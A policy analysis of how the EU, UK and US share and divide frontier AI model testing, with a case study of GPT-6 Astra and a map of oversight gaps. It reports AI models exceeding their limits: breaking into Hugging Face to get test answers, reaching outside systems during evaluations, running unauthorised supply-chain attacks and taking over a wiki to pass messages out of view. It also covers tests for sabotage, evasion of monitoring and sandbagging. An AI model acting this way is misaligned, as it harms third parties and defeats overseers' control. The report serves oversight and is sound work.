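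Participants liked the proposal overall but asked for clarifications and suggested changes to how the AI Office would score financial and management independence. The report gives the office's current views, which may change as the field develops. The scores would help the office decide how much weight to give an evaluation that a developer presents, but they would not make the evaluation binding.

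### Whether a British or American test could count in the EU

A test by AISI could help OpenAI or Anthropic keep its promise under the code. The institute has the expertise and a government pays for it, so developers have no obvious financial influence over it. Its operational independence is less clear, because the developer decides when AISI gets a model, in what form and for how long. AISI noted in OpenAI's system card that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on Astra. CAISI's independence would raise a similar question, particularly since Anthropic has promised to supply government testers with staff and computing power.

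The AI Office could also use a foreign test in its own supervision. It can ask a developer for information it needs to check compliance, which could include a report the developer received from AISI. If the report were detailed enough, the office might not need to repeat the test. But nothing in the AI Act makes a foreign result conclusive, and the developer may have agreed with AISI to keep parts of the report confidential.

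*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposed that AISI and the AI Office recognise each other's results, agree on who evaluates which systems and run joint tests of models already on the market. Tests that need sensitive information or special access would stay separate. This is sensible for security, but it excludes much of the most valuable work from the cooperation, since testing an unreleased model without safeguards requires such access. The paper also recommended that both bodies interpret results separately where the methods are uncertain, as they are in much of AI testing today.

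### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a good case for comparing testers because many examined it within three months. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the company's safety framework, which none of its earlier models had reached.

AISI tested Astra before its release and again later. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers the later tests. The institute switched off the hacking safeguards and had the model attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Astra broke in on 11 runs, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A real company might be harder to break into, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave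 the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

It is unclear whether a US agency tested Astra. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says the government was among the first testers, but no agency appears to have published a result, and OpenAI's system card does not appear to report one.

| Tester | When | Version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
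| OpenAI | Before release | Several, with and without safeguards | Hacking, biology, AI research, alignment and how easily monitors can follow the model's reasoning |
| AISI, first round | Before release | Exact checkpoint not stated | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage of safety research, ability to evade monitoring |
| AISI, second round | Report of 1 December | Hacking safeguards off | Breaking into a well-defended network |
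| ENISA | From about a week after release | Not public | Hacking; no results published |
| US agencies | Unconfirmed | Not public | Not public |
| Apollo Research | Three days | Near-final checkpoint | Deception and sabotage |
| SecureBio | Before release | Versions with and without safeguards | Biology |
| Irregular, a security company | Results in the system card | Exact checkpoint not stated | Hacking |

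The closest thing to a repeated test was in biology, where OpenAI and SecureBio apparently used the same virology questions, supplied by SecureBio. The model scored 55.8% in OpenAI's test, before any adjustment for refusals, and 57.8% in SecureBio's. With fixed questions and clear answers, the second test added little except confidence in the first result.

The hacking tests covered similar subjects but led to different conclusions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts watched the model build a working attack on a hardened browser in 29 hours and adapt it to the official release in another 12. OpenAI had given Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked in an isolated environment without the public internet. The targets may also have differed. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" refers to hardened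 systems, so an authority with only Irregular's report might have rated the model lower.

OpenAI and AISI differed most on whether Astra stays within its instructions. OpenAI gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting shortcut in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55% of runs and Astra never did, which OpenAI presented as progress. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, since Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of target but not another. An authority that relied on OpenAI's test alone would have missed the supply-chain attacks.

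### What a second test is worth

A second test is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and each of two testers misses it with probability m. If their errors have a correlation of r, the probability that both miss the flaw is

m² + r·m(1 − m).

The first term is the probability for two independent testers, and the rest is what their shared blind spots add. At r = 0 the testers' mistakes are unrelated, and at r = 1 they always miss the same flaws. The figures below assume m = 0.4 and are illustrative, because nobody has measured m or r for real AI testers.

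| Correlation (r) | One tester misses the flaw | Both miss it | Reduction from the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second tester lowers the risk of a miss from 40% to 28%. Improving the first test until it missed only 28% of flaws would achieve the same, and might cost less. The benefit also depends on how common such flaws are. If one model in ten had one, the second tester would catch one additional flaw in about every 83 models. That could be well worth it for a flaw that might help someone build a biological weapon, but not for a minor flaw. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which become more likely with each additional tester that can raise one.

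The correlation depends on how the testers work. Two teams that use the same public tasks, the same checkpoint and the same AI grader will tend to miss the same things. If a model recognises both tests as tests and behaves well in them, even a tenth team using similar methods may not help. Common methods make one authority's results easier for another to understand, but they make an independent repeat less valuable. A sensible second tester would rerun a small sample of the first test to check it and spend the rest of its time on something different, as AISI did with its supply-chain simulations.

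One drawback of separate reviews is delay. If three authorities had reviewed Astra one after another for 30 days each, starting on its release date, the last would have finished on 2 December, two weeks after OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2. Parallel reviews avoid this delay, but the developer must then support three teams at once, and no team can build on another's findings.

Staff are even scarcer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body, while the AI Office began enforcement with 36 people in its evaluation unit. If they spent a month repeating AISI's hacking tests, they would have less time for risks that AISI does not examine. Having more bodies test a model also creates more places where it can run without safeguards. During AISI's accident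 in July, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with its misuse filters off, took the other two.

### What authorities could share first

Authorities already share testing methods, which are the easiest thing to share. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, and the network publishes guidance. Sharing private test questions requires more care, because developers could train models on any that leaked.

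Authorities could next share raw results, together with the exact model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, computing limits and number of attempts. A second authority that has the transcripts can grade the model's behaviour by its own standards without running the model again. The network tried something like this in 2025, when Canada, Kenya and South Korea analysed transcripts of hacking tests that other members had run. Transcripts can contain working attacks and trade secrets, so the authorities would need secure storage and often the developer's consent.

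Authorities could also audit each other's testers, as the EU and the FDA did with inspectors. For example, they could give an institute a model with a known hidden flaw and see whether the institute finds it. AISI has run a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. Testing two institutes on several flaws would give a rough estimate of how often each institute misses a flaw and how often both miss the same one, the two numbers the calculation above lacks.

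Decisions about release are much harder to share. AISI has no power to restrict a model, and the Commission must apply EU law, including its rules on fundamental rights. The two could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits of a release justify the risk, as EMA and the FDA did over lecanemab. Governments would also have to keep classified findings to themselves, except perhaps among close intelligence partners. An American agency could still tell the Commission that a model deserves a closer look, but the Commission would then have to gather its own evidence.

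## Models and risks that no authority tests

GPT-6 Astra had many testers, but some models and risks have none. Sometimes each public body assumes that another is responsible. In other cases, no single body has both the legal right to test and the staff and methods to do it.

### Models used inside a company

Developers can use a model for months before they sell it, and some models never reach the market. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, as Pistillo points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). Internal models are often a company's most capable, and companies increasingly use them to help develop the next ones.

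In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the hosting company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, in an isolated environment and with some safeguards reduced. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause.

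The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and a more capable prototype. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype and had since deactivated it. No public body has said it tested the prototype before the attack.

Accounts differ on how EU authorities found out. According to Commission officials cited by Foo (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission privately about their incidents before making them public. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, as saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament. Either way, the Commission depended on OpenAI to tell it. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, so it could not have demanded an evaluation in July even if the law covered the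 prototype.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers the incident. The Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack, because that duty applies to providers of models already on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The case for a duty to report is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, at least if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover the model responsible.

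Pistillo offers another way to bring internal models under the Act. The Act's preamble treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use in the EU. A company that ran the system only in California might fall outside this reading. The preamble also exempts purely internal processes if they affect nobody's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. OpenAI would struggle to use that exemption after its models broke into another company.

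The Commission is acting as though it can at least ask about internal testing. In its first requests for information, it asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

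American authorities also responded after the event. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from both companies. The commission does not test models.

State law addresses internal use more directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that Illinois lists development among the activities that trigger its law. But the main disclosure duties in both states begin with deployment, and neither state can test a model itself. Congress would widen this gap in oversight if it suspended the state laws before a federal replacement was working.

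### Anthropic's September disclosure

Anthropic's incidents show how hard it can be for a company to find such problems in its own records. On 30 July, it announced that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking evaluations. On 9 September, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The search had missed the relevant transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR.

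All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. One of the four models was an internal research model.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real and acted recklessly. An authority that relied on the July report would have had a milder account than the September one, even though Anthropic published the July report promptly.

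Random checks by an outside authority would probably not have caught these incidents either. The three from July involved six test runs among about 141,000. An inspector who read the transcripts of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A targeted search would do better, but it would require access to the company's records and some idea of what to look for.

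METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. No public body has announced an investigation with similar access. METR has that access because Anthropic agreed to it, so another company could refuse.

### Developers that sign no agreement

A company that makes no agreement with a national institute and does not sign the EU's Code of Practice may release a model before any Western authority has seen it. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which it published for anyone to download. According to The Next Web, developers ranked Kimi K3 above GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 in a blind coding comparison.

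CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 that month, but too late to delay its release, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Chinese regulators do review public AI services before launch, mainly for prohibited content.

The AI Office has the strongest legal position over such a developer. The Act covers any company that offers its model in the EU, whether or not the company signs the code. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the office sent its first requests for information to companies in Asia as well as Europe and the US. Fortune (2026) names China's DeepSeek among the developers the office will monitor. Enforcement would be harder, because a developer with no office and little revenue in the EU has less to lose from a fine and might tolerate losing access to the EU market.

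### Models that someone else has altered

Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, for example to remove its safeguards. The new version may behave very differently from the one the developer or an institute tested.

In July 2026, a research report alleged that Hugging Face gave users access to tools that could generate child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. People often make such tools by retraining an existing image model, so its original developer may never have seen the harmful version.

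The AI Act makes few people who modify a general-purpose model responsible for testing the result. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they normally become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so the person who does it has no duties as a provider. The original developer can say that it did not make the change, and the hosting platform can say that it built neither version.

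The Commission's legal powers come closest to covering the gap, because it can act against platforms as well as model developers. AISI and CAISI may be better placed to do the tests. They can retrain an open model and measure what it can do without its safeguards, which gives some warning about many altered copies. But someone else might add an ability using data or expertise that the institutes lack, and the institutes cannot test a version that its maker keeps private.

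### Biological risk and loss of control

The American framework of August 2026 concentrates on hacking and does not settle who tests for other dangers. CAISI comes closest to being the responsible tester for biological risk. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025, it listed biosecurity and chemical weapons among its priorities, alongside cybersecurity. But outsiders cannot tell how often CAISI tests for these risks if it does not publish the results. The known biology tests of GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI and SecureBio.

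No US agency has clear responsibility for testing loss of control, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot readily stop it. Tests of hacking ability are a poor substitute because they would not show whether agents were likely to do what OpenAI's did in the spring of 2026, when they took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm.

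Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face incident. It would require developers to be able to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. A shutdown switch would help in a case like the wiki only after somebody had noticed the agents' activity.

AISI comes closest to testing for loss of control, as in its work on sabotage and evasion of monitoring with Astra. The AI Office has the legal right to run similar tests on models in the EU market but has not yet used it. The right covers these tests because the Commission's guidance lists loss of control as a systemic risk, along with biological attacks, hacking and large-scale manipulation.

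### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exclusion applies to systems, so the Commission still has authority over a general-purpose model that its developer also sells to civilian customers.

In January 2026, for example, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving its services access to models from the French developer Mistral. The AI Office can examine the models that Mistral sells to the public. But if the ministry used one of them to build a system for choosing targets, neither the AI Office nor a French market surveillance authority could test that system under the Act. A dangerous fault might appear only in that system, perhaps because the military had retrained the model or connected it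 to weapons.

The ministry comes closest to covering this gap. Armed forces have good reason to test what they use, since a faulty system can kill their own soldiers. They also know the conditions in which it will operate. But they may be less concerned about dangers to others, and outsiders can rarely check secret tests. The same problems arise when an intelligence agency both uses and tests a model. The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, before the June order gave it a leading role in testing.

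### A matrix of the gaps

In the table, "entitled" means a body can test the model without its developer's permission, and "able" means it appears to have suitable staff and methods. "Able" therefore often means a test is possible only if the developer agrees. The federal column covers CAISI, the NSA and the armed forces.

| Gap | EU (Commission) | US federal bodies | US states | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
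| Model used only inside a company | Neither clearly; the right is in dispute | Able | Neither | Able |
| Open model from a developer outside all agreements, before release | Neither clearly | Able | Neither | Able |
| The same model after release | Both, on a small scale | Both | Entitled | Both |
| Altered model that its maker publishes | Both, for a few samples | Both, for a few samples | Entitled | Both, for a few samples |
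| Altered model that its maker keeps private | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Biological risk of a closed model on the market | Entitled | Able | Neither | Able |
| Loss of control of a closed model on the market | Entitled | Able in part, but no agency has the task | Neither | Able |
| Military and national security systems | Neither; member states test their own | Both, for their own systems | Neither | Both, for its own systems |

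The Commission has most of the legal right to test closed models, while the British and American institutes have most of the practical ability. The Commission's rating could improve quickly if the AI Office hired more staff or completed a demanding evaluation. For internal models, it would also need a clearer legal right to test them.

### Whether some gaps are deliberate

Lawmakers left some of these gaps on purpose. EU governments kept national security for themselves, and the exclusion of research lets developers experiment without asking a regulator first. Testing every internal model could also occupy an authority's whole staff with models that nobody would ever use, because developers save many versions during training and discard most of them. The authority would need deep access to trade secrets. More tests without safeguards would also make an accident like AISI's in July more likely.

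These are good reasons not to test every version, but weaker ones for exempting a highly capable model that a company runs for months with access to the company's computers. A regulator could examine a few such models without supervising all research. The Hugging Face attack also weakens the argument that internal work is a company's own business, because the victim was a different company.

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to incident reporting, which costs much less than testing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. American states have since added their own. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about the German wiki, so the EU's system can alert a regulator to an unusual case.

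But a company can report only what it notices. OpenAI did not discover the wiki activity itself, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that it sets no obvious deadline for strange behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had filed its report, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported in time.

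Küsters compares AI unfavourably with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft. The comparison is useful because it shows that investigators can examine accidents without first inspecting every prototype that a manufacturer wants to test. An AI investigator would still depend on someone reporting the incident, and a hidden intrusion is much easier to miss than a crash.

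Tests after release can reveal a dangerous ability in a model like Kimi K3 and help others prepare for it, even if copies are already in circulation. They could not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

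## Proposed ways of dividing the work

Researchers and governments have suggested or already use five main ways to divide the testing of AI models: a central tester for a whole union, recognition of national institutes' results, a lead tester for each model, a division by subject, and an international body. Most of the proposals include little detail about procedure, so applying them all to the same case helps show how they would work.

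Suppose an American developer has a model with serious hacking ability and plans to release it in the United States, the UK and the EU in 30 days. CAISI and AISI have agreements with the developer. The developer must notify the Commission of the model, but the Commission's right to examine it before the EU launch is doubtful. Under the June order, the US government could have the model for 30 days before any trusted partner received it. If British and European testers had to wait for the Americans to finish, they would start on the day of release.

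### The Oxford proposals

Thurnherr and colleagues, in their 2025 brief for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sorted the shared work of AISI and the EU's AI Office into four levels:

- **Collaboration:** staff from both bodies work on a problem together.
- **Coordination:** each body adapts its own work to fit the other's.
- **Communication:** they exchange information, but neither expects the other to change anything.
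- **Separation:** each works alone.

How closely national institutes and supranational regulators should work together depends largely on how sensitive the information is. They should collaborate when little of it is secret and neither can solve the problem alone. They should work separately when sharing would expose secrets, take more staff time than it is worth, or force them to compromise on differing priorities.

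For testing, the brief recommends that AISI and the AI Office specialise. AISI might develop new methods, study the most advanced capabilities and build open-source testing software. The AI Office might standardise the tests, fit them into regulatory procedures and support outside evaluators. This division matched their experience in March 2025, when AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. But specialisation works badly if one side's results are useful only in its own country or reflect its own political priorities, because the other side then gets little in return.

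The brief also proposes a memorandum of understanding between the two bodies, jointly funded researchers who rotate between them, and a guide to how each defines an incident. The brief sets no deadlines, includes no procedure for disputes, and leaves the details to policymakers and civil society.

A related paper from the same initiative, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), is about who should design the tests. This need not be the body that runs them. A government can write tests itself, work with contractors, give grants to independent groups or leave the work to AI companies. The paper suggests first asking who has the necessary skills and information, and then who is suitable, given problems such as a company's conflict of interest in assessing its own model. In the 30-day case, government staff or security-cleared contractors could write the hacking tests even if another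 body ran them.

### One central tester for a union

The EU already gives the Commission sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models. The main advantage of a single supervisor is that it pools scarce specialists. The AI Office's AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Dividing them among the 27 member states would leave one or two people in each. A single supervisor also prevents developers from choosing the most lenient member state.

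In the 30-day case, the developer could voluntarily give the AI Office early access. Otherwise, the office would probably have to wait for the EU launch before it could demand the model. The Commission would then decide for the whole EU. Member states that disagreed could object through the European AI Board but could not run a rival evaluation under the Act. CAISI and AISI would still do their own tests, because a central EU tester removes duplication only within the EU. The developer could also launch in America first and in Europe later.

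The main objection is that everyone depends on one office that may be slow. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the Commission's working methods do not suit a technology that changes so fast. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has called the AI Act a strong basis for dealing with such risks and promised to keep enforcing it, but that does not answer Voss's complaint about speed. Supporters could reply more convincingly that expanding one understaffed office is easier than building 27 good ones.

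In the United States, several groups want strong federal oversight without giving the federal government exclusive power. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and at least 17 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that lets states go further. California is already considering proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A state monitor might catch something a federal tester had missed, but the developer would have to satisfy two examiners.

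Mandatory independent testing has been harder to pass than disclosure rules. CSIS found that New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill became law. Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework, a proposal for legislators, focuses on what the largest developers should disclose.

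### Recognising another institute's results

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISI and the AI Office recognise each other's evaluation results. The closest working example is the EU–US agreement on drug factory inspections. This would let a regulator use an experienced institute now instead of spending years building its own. The brief singles out AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which could also help developers show they comply with the AI Act.

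In the 30-day case, CAISI might test the model for 20 days and send its report to London and Brussels, where officials would have 10 days to read it. Only CAISI would need access to the model. AISI and the Commission would have to accept its finding on hacking ability, but each government would decide for itself how to respond. The Commission, for example, could use the finding to help justify measures after the EU launch. Because a single mistake by CAISI would otherwise affect all three markets, AISI and the AI Office would need a narrow right to reject the finding, for example if they could prove that CAISI had tested the wrong version.

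Recognition would remove the most duplication of any design, but if a report from any recognised institute counted everywhere, developers would have a reason to choose the institute they expected to be easiest. The authorities could prevent this by choosing the institute themselves. They would also have to agree on which risks it should test for, because any it left out would go untested in all three places.

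Critics can object that European decisions would depend on an institute that answers to another government and may keep its methods secret. The Oxford brief partly answers this objection by reserving collaboration, including recognition, for work that involves little sensitive information. The hacking model would therefore not qualify. Recognition would be much better suited to routine tests with fixed questions and clear answers.

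### A lead tester for each model

In one design, a single institute tests each model and the others comment on its work before it reaches a conclusion. Nobody appears to have published a detailed version for AI. The nearest proposal is the Oxford brief's call for clear policies on who evaluates which systems, and the best working example is the EU's centralised procedure for authorising medicines.

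A timetable for the 30-day case might look like this:

1. On days 1 and 2, the three authorities choose AISI as the lead, and the developer gives it the model with and without safeguards.
2. From day 3 to day 16, AISI runs its tests, including some that CAISI and the AI Office have requested.
3. From day 17 to day 21, the other two read the transcripts and a draft report, and send their comments.
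4. From day 22 to day 27, AISI repeats any disputed tests.
5. By day 30, AISI issues its report with any dissenting views, and each government makes its own decision.

The developer has to support only one testing team, and the version of the model without safeguards runs in only one place. The other authorities can point out a mistake while there is still time to correct it, which they can't do under plain recognition. Each model also has a named tester, so no authority can assume that somebody else is examining it.

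Critics could object that 30 days is too short, since EMA's committee has up to 210 days to assess a medicine. Supporters can reply that computer-based tests are quick. AISI's July exercise, for example, took four days. This reply is good for hacking tests, although people still need time to read the transcripts. It is weaker for studies of whether a model helps people with laboratory work, because the participants have to do the experiments.

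Choosing the lead institute could be harder than keeping to the timetable. A developer allowed to choose could pick a lenient institute, as critics fear drug companies do when they choose a reference state. If the authorities chose instead, the US government might refuse to let a British institute lead tests of an American model that could be used as a weapon. Agreeing on a rule in advance, such as a rota, would prevent arguments about this during the 30 days. The testers would also have no equivalent of the Commission's final decision on medicines, so a serious disagreement could end with the model on sale in one market and delayed in another.

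### Dividing tests by subject

National bodies could run tests that involve secrets, such as those for hacking and weapons, while a regulator checks whether the developer has met its safety duties. The Oxford brief supports this division for sensitive work because sharing a secret more widely than necessary gives attackers more places to steal it from. The division also fits the EU treaties' rule on national security. The NSA's classified hacking tests and the AI Office's compliance questions already roughly follow this pattern.

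In the 30-day case, CAISI or the NSA would test the model's hacking ability for the United States, and AISI would do so for the UK. The EU could use ENISA, which already tests models for this, although it is an EU agency rather than a national body. Each would need access to the model. The AI Office would examine the developer's risk assessment and safeguards, and could test for large-scale manipulation once it had the right to demand the model.

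But security and compliance overlap, because the AI Act also requires developers to assess the risk of hacking. If AISI found that a model could break into a defended network and the developer had told the Commission that it could not, the AI Office would have to decide whether the developer's assessment broke the law, which would be very hard to do without understanding AISI's test.

Thurnherr and colleagues answer that the two bodies can still align the less sensitive parts of such tests. For instance, AISI could tell the AI Office that the model had exceeded an agreed level of hacking ability without revealing the tasks. The warning could prompt the Commission to evaluate the model, but it would provide too little evidence to justify a fine.

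If the subject of a test determined who ran it, developers would have little room for forum shopping. Several national bodies would still repeat similar hacking tests, and risks that fit neither category could go untested, such as loss of control, which no US agency clearly has the job of testing for. In October 2026, a US government group called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on the risks from AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). This was a small step, because a report could help assign the job of testing for loss of control but would not itself test any models.

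### An international body and the Finland–Norway initiative

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the most prominent proposal for an international body. The text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three requests:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
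- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The call had 22 signatories at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland had two signatories, its president and its prime minister. The other countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and notes that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

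The proposed institution would monitor and coordinate more than it would test. The text gives it no power to obtain or examine a model, or to stop a release. "Verification" might eventually include inspections, but the signatories did not define the word. They also addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies, so it is unclear who would enforce the requirement.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the call, and Virkkunen said afterwards that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The US objects partly on the grounds that international rules would hold back innovation, and partly over sovereignty. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center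 on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Virkkunen replies that good regulation builds the trust innovation needs. Supporters can add that the US accepts some cooperation, since it has made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

The initiative has gained some support since September, but the institution does not exist. On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced another declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration lists the Finland–Norway call among the efforts it builds on. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools.

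Only six countries signed in Paris: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had signed the September call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The US treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement. Developers' support is still useful, because an international body without legal powers would depend on their consent.

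Norway has also pursued cooperation with the UK, which signed neither declaration. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments say that AISI and its counterpart AI Norway will share good practice in testing, but they accept no legal obligations. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. By early December, no government appeared to have opened negotiations on the institution that Finland and Norway proposed.

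In the 30-day case, CAISI and AISI would still test the model, and the developer would decide which other evaluators got access before release. The international body would compare the results with an agreed threshold and call the states together if the model crossed it. Countries without a testing institute, perhaps Moldova or Kenya, would then get a warning they might otherwise miss. Each government would still make its own decision. If the testers disagreed, the body could compare their methods or ask the developer to allow another test, but it could not impose a conclusion.

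Common standards would make it easier to avoid repeat tests, but governments could still disagree about which body should set them. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, according to Nemko Digital's *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026). Its members include Russia and Brazil, and it too aims to set global standards. If the two bodies set different standards, governments and developers could choose whichever are easier to meet.

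The existing network of AI institutes shows that an international body can do less than its founders intended. According to the UK government, leaders at the 2024 Seoul summit wanted the network to share information about models' capabilities and risks and to monitor incidents. Its published work has mostly been about testing methods, which members can discuss without revealing secrets.

### When a government refuses to share

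The US government could refuse to share its test results or stop the developer from giving the model to foreign testers. Withholding results would hurt recognition most, because the other authorities would have no US results to recognise. A non-American lead tester could continue. The AI Office, AISI and ENISA could still run their own tests if they had the model, though with less information.

Withholding the model before release would stop foreign testing under every design, and a delay would shorten it. If the White House asked the developer to keep the model from AISI for the first 25 days, the institute would have only five days left to test it. An export-control order like the one in June could leave it no time at all.

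If the developer goes ahead with the EU launch, the Commission could then demand the model. The US government could avoid this by blocking the launch too, at a cost to the American developer. It might instead allow sales to European customers but forbid the developer from handing over the model's weights or a version without safeguards. The AI Office could then test the public version, but its demand for deeper access would conflict with American law. AISI could test the public version only as a customer.

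| Design | Duplication | Forum shopping | Main gap | If US results stay secret | If foreign testers cannot get the model before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central tester for a union | Low inside the union, unchanged outside | Low inside the union | Anything the central tester is too slow to examine | Works | The AI Office can act after an EU launch |
| Recognition | Lowest | High if the developer picks the institute | Whatever the recognised test leaves out | Fails for American tests | Others depend entirely on the American report |
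| Lead tester | Low | Low if the authorities choose the lead | Models that no developer submits | Works with a lead outside the US | Works only with an American lead that shares its results |
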